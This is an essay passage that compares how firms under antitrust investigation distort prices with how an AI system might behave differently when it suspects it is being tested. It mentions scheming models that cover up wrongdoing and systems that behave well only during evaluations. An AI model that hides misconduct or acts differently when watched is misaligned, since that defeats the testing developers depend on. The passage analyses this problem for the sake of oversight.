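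Firms can also act to mislead observers. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up well enough to look as lawful as an honest trader. In the egg case, if quotations fell after the producers learned of the investigation, as alleged, that would be a similar response.

But pretending to compete is expensive for a firm. In the two-firm market with a cost of 20, charging the Bertrand price of 46.7 instead of the joint price of 60 would cost each firm 178 per period. An AI system may have to behave well only during a short test, and may lose little by doing so. Economists can also use prices that a firm set before it had any reason to expect an investigation, because the firm can no longer change them. Records of a model's ordinary use are the nearest equivalent, provided that the model didn't also treat that use as a possible test.

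How a firm distorts its prices under investigation depends on what it hopes to gain. Firms suspected of running a cartel want to look competitive, while firms seeking approval for a merger may want to look uncompetitive. If the two firms cut their prices to 46.7 before a merger review, an economist who assumed Bertrand pricing would correctly infer a cost of 20 and forecast that the merger would raise prices to 60, an increase of 29%. If they stayed at 60, the same economist would forecast an increase of only 17%. An investigator who knows what a firm wants can therefore predict the direction of the distortion. The developer of an AI system doesn't know what the system wants, and so may not know whether its suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour look better or worse.
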